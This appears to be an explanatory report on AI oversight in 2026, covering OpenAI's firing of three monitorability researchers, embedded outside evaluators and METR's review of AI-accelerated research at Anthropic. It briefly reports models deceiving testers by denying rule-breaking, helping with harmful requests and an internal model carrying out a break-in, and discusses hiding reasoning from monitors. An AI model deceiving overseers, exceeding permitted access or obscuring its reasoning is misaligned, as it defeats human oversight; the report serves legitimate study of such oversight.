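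This is one anonymous account, and OpenAI does publish on some awkward subjects. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company's research leaders cited its papers, blog posts and open-source tests on monitorability (how well people can follow a model's reasoning and catch misbehaviour). These publications don't answer the former employee's complaint, because studies that nobody proposed would not appear among them.

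### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI made that statement to defend firing Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. All three had worked on monitorability before joining the company. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, which argued that developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning. At OpenAI, they raised concerns about new designs that could make models harder to understand.

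On 1 September, The Information claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, the company began investigating the leak. According to the Journal, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

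OpenAI said the researchers had violated "clear policies" on handling sensitive information, and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It also said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what they described in their open letter. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

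The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation. The table combines Wang's account in the Journal with posts by Korbak and Balesni reported in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, as OpenAI's main technical contact for its Hugging Face investigation |
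| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He leaked nothing |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |

OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access, which makes it harder to tell what the company thought she had done wrong. All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and received no written explanation. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

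Nobody has publicly established what sensitive information the researchers mishandled, if any, or who gave The Information its story. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, of passing on secrets. Greenblatt denies it. The disappearing messages make it harder for OpenAI to prove that anyone shared a secret and for the researchers to clear themselves. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they protect conversations if someone steals a phone.

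OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if the company has also dismissed employees who used Signal in the same way but never criticised its plans, whereas the researchers' explanation would be more convincing if it only warned such employees.

Wang also said that they weren't the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. In 2024, the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on its safety team for future superintelligent systems. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it wasn't clear what they were accused of leaking. Two episodes don't prove that OpenAI targets safety staff. Safety researchers often work with outside groups, so they have more chances than most employees to break the rules about talking to outsiders.

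The dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI had a good reason for them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear makes sense, because an employee who doesn't know which message got Korbak fired may decide to send none. The three wrote in their open letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that employees were now unclear about where they stood. OpenAI could keep the details of the case private and still tell staff which channels they may use and which subjects need approval.

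### Informal ties with outsiders

The contacts between Balesni and Greenblatt show why a company might both value and fear such ties. Greenblatt, an outsider, got a warning to people with authority at OpenAI because Balesni, an employee, knew him and took him seriously. In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that leave less of a model's reasoning visible. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

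Balesni says OpenAI then authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, and that he sent Greenblatt a version of the new proposal without company secrets. The researchers' letter, quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, also says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before he shared materials. Removing these details may not always protect a secret, even if both people act in good faith. If an employee asks an outside expert how to monitor a model that writes down very little of its reasoning, the expert may guess that the company is building one.

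Hansen found at an electronics company that complicated knowledge needs strong ties. If that holds for frontier AI, a general crackdown on outside contact would probably stop more safety conversations than leaks. The idea behind a new design can fit in a single message to an acquaintance, but conveying a vague doubt about how a model behaves usually takes several long conversations between people who trust each other, which a company can discourage much more easily. A rival that receives a leaked idea may lack the know-how to make it work, although frontier companies have plenty of skilled people who could work it out.

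The safety community is small and close-knit, so a few people may learn the secrets of several companies. Greenblatt has since joined METR, and some METR staff now work inside Anthropic. Reuters reported that AI companies worry about embedded evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. But people who know each other across companies can also pass on a warning faster than any formal process.

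A company could ask staff to use a recorded channel when they talk to outside assessors. An employee accused of leaking could then show exactly what she had sent. But she would probably be less frank about her managers on that channel, so assessors would also need a way to speak to her in private.

### Testing each other's models

Companies can get some outside judgement of their models' safety without revealing their designs. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models. Anthropic's models often declined to answer when they might have been wrong, while OpenAI's answered more questions but made up more facts, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models*. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were also more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, and OpenAI's were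 more likely to help with harmful requests.

Another company's staff noticed these things, but the people who built the models may already have known about them. To show that outsiders caught something new, each company would have had to record what it already knew before seeing the other's results.

In September 2026, the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, which would ban them from keeping each other's data. The agreement would not cover models still in development, but an internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. Testers who see only a model's answers also can't check what its training rewarded.

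### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. She can learn how a model was trained without depending on the company for promotion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. OpenAI has described outside testers as a protection against "self-confirmation".

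In a company with many compartments, an embedded evaluator might be one of the few people who can see into several at once. She could have connected OpenAI's June alert with its July outage, for example. For the same reason, her user account would be one of the most valuable to steal.

The terms of these arrangements vary a lot. The table compares METR's access at Anthropic, reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, with a pilot that METR and Redwood ran at OpenAI, reported in The Straits Times. The pilot examined OpenAI's monitoring system and was separate from the Hugging Face investigation.

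| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Announced 15 October 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
| People | Six | Two, one from each organisation |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff, with an escort and devices that stayed on the premises |
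| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents and practices | A broad public summary, while OpenAI received the full 61-page report |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can publicly question them | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had |

The difference in redaction rights matters most to readers. If a company removes the three most worrying findings from a list of ten, the remaining seven will look like the whole result unless the evaluators can say that three are missing. With that disclosure, readers at least know to be careful. OpenAI's pilot was an early trial, and METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities they found that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

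Anthropic doesn't give METR access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the model's design). At OpenAI, intellectual property caused friction during the separate Hugging Face investigation. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing it, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access.

The dismissed researchers were worried about model architecture, which companies have an obvious reason to keep secret. METR could test whether a model's written reasoning had become less informative, but it might not find out why, or whether the next design would be worse. A company could perhaps tell evaluators how much thinking a new design allows between written steps without explaining how the design works.

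METR's terms at Anthropic are better than those of other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but said the terms fell well short of that pledge, because the projects are brief, the assessors have no access to Slack and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, makes a similar complaint in *OpenAI's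 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The details mostly support the critics. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than what METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so it is closer to a specialist contractor than an outside check.

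Apollo's terms are more promising. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't ask it to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the claim or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing office rumours as findings. But if an engineer tells Apollo that her group switched off a monitor during a training run, Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI also selects the staff Apollo can interview, so it might easily guess who talked. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal, which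 gives the company some reason not to refuse lightly. After the October dismissals, employees may still want a promise of protection before they agree to an interview.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most informative assessment published by early December 2026 came from a separate project at Anthropic that predated the embedded programme. METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR thought AI had caused most of the acceleration.

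Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but thought Anthropic was right to make them.

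The redactions matter more because the evidence didn't clearly support one conclusion. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence, but they can't assess it without access.

Access seems to have changed the evaluators' minds. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If so, capable outsiders relying on public information had been quite wrong.

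METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

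METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report couldn't have known how close Anthropic's estimate was to that threshold, or how unsure the company was about it. Anthropic could have disclosed both facts without giving rivals any useful hint about how it had sped up its research.
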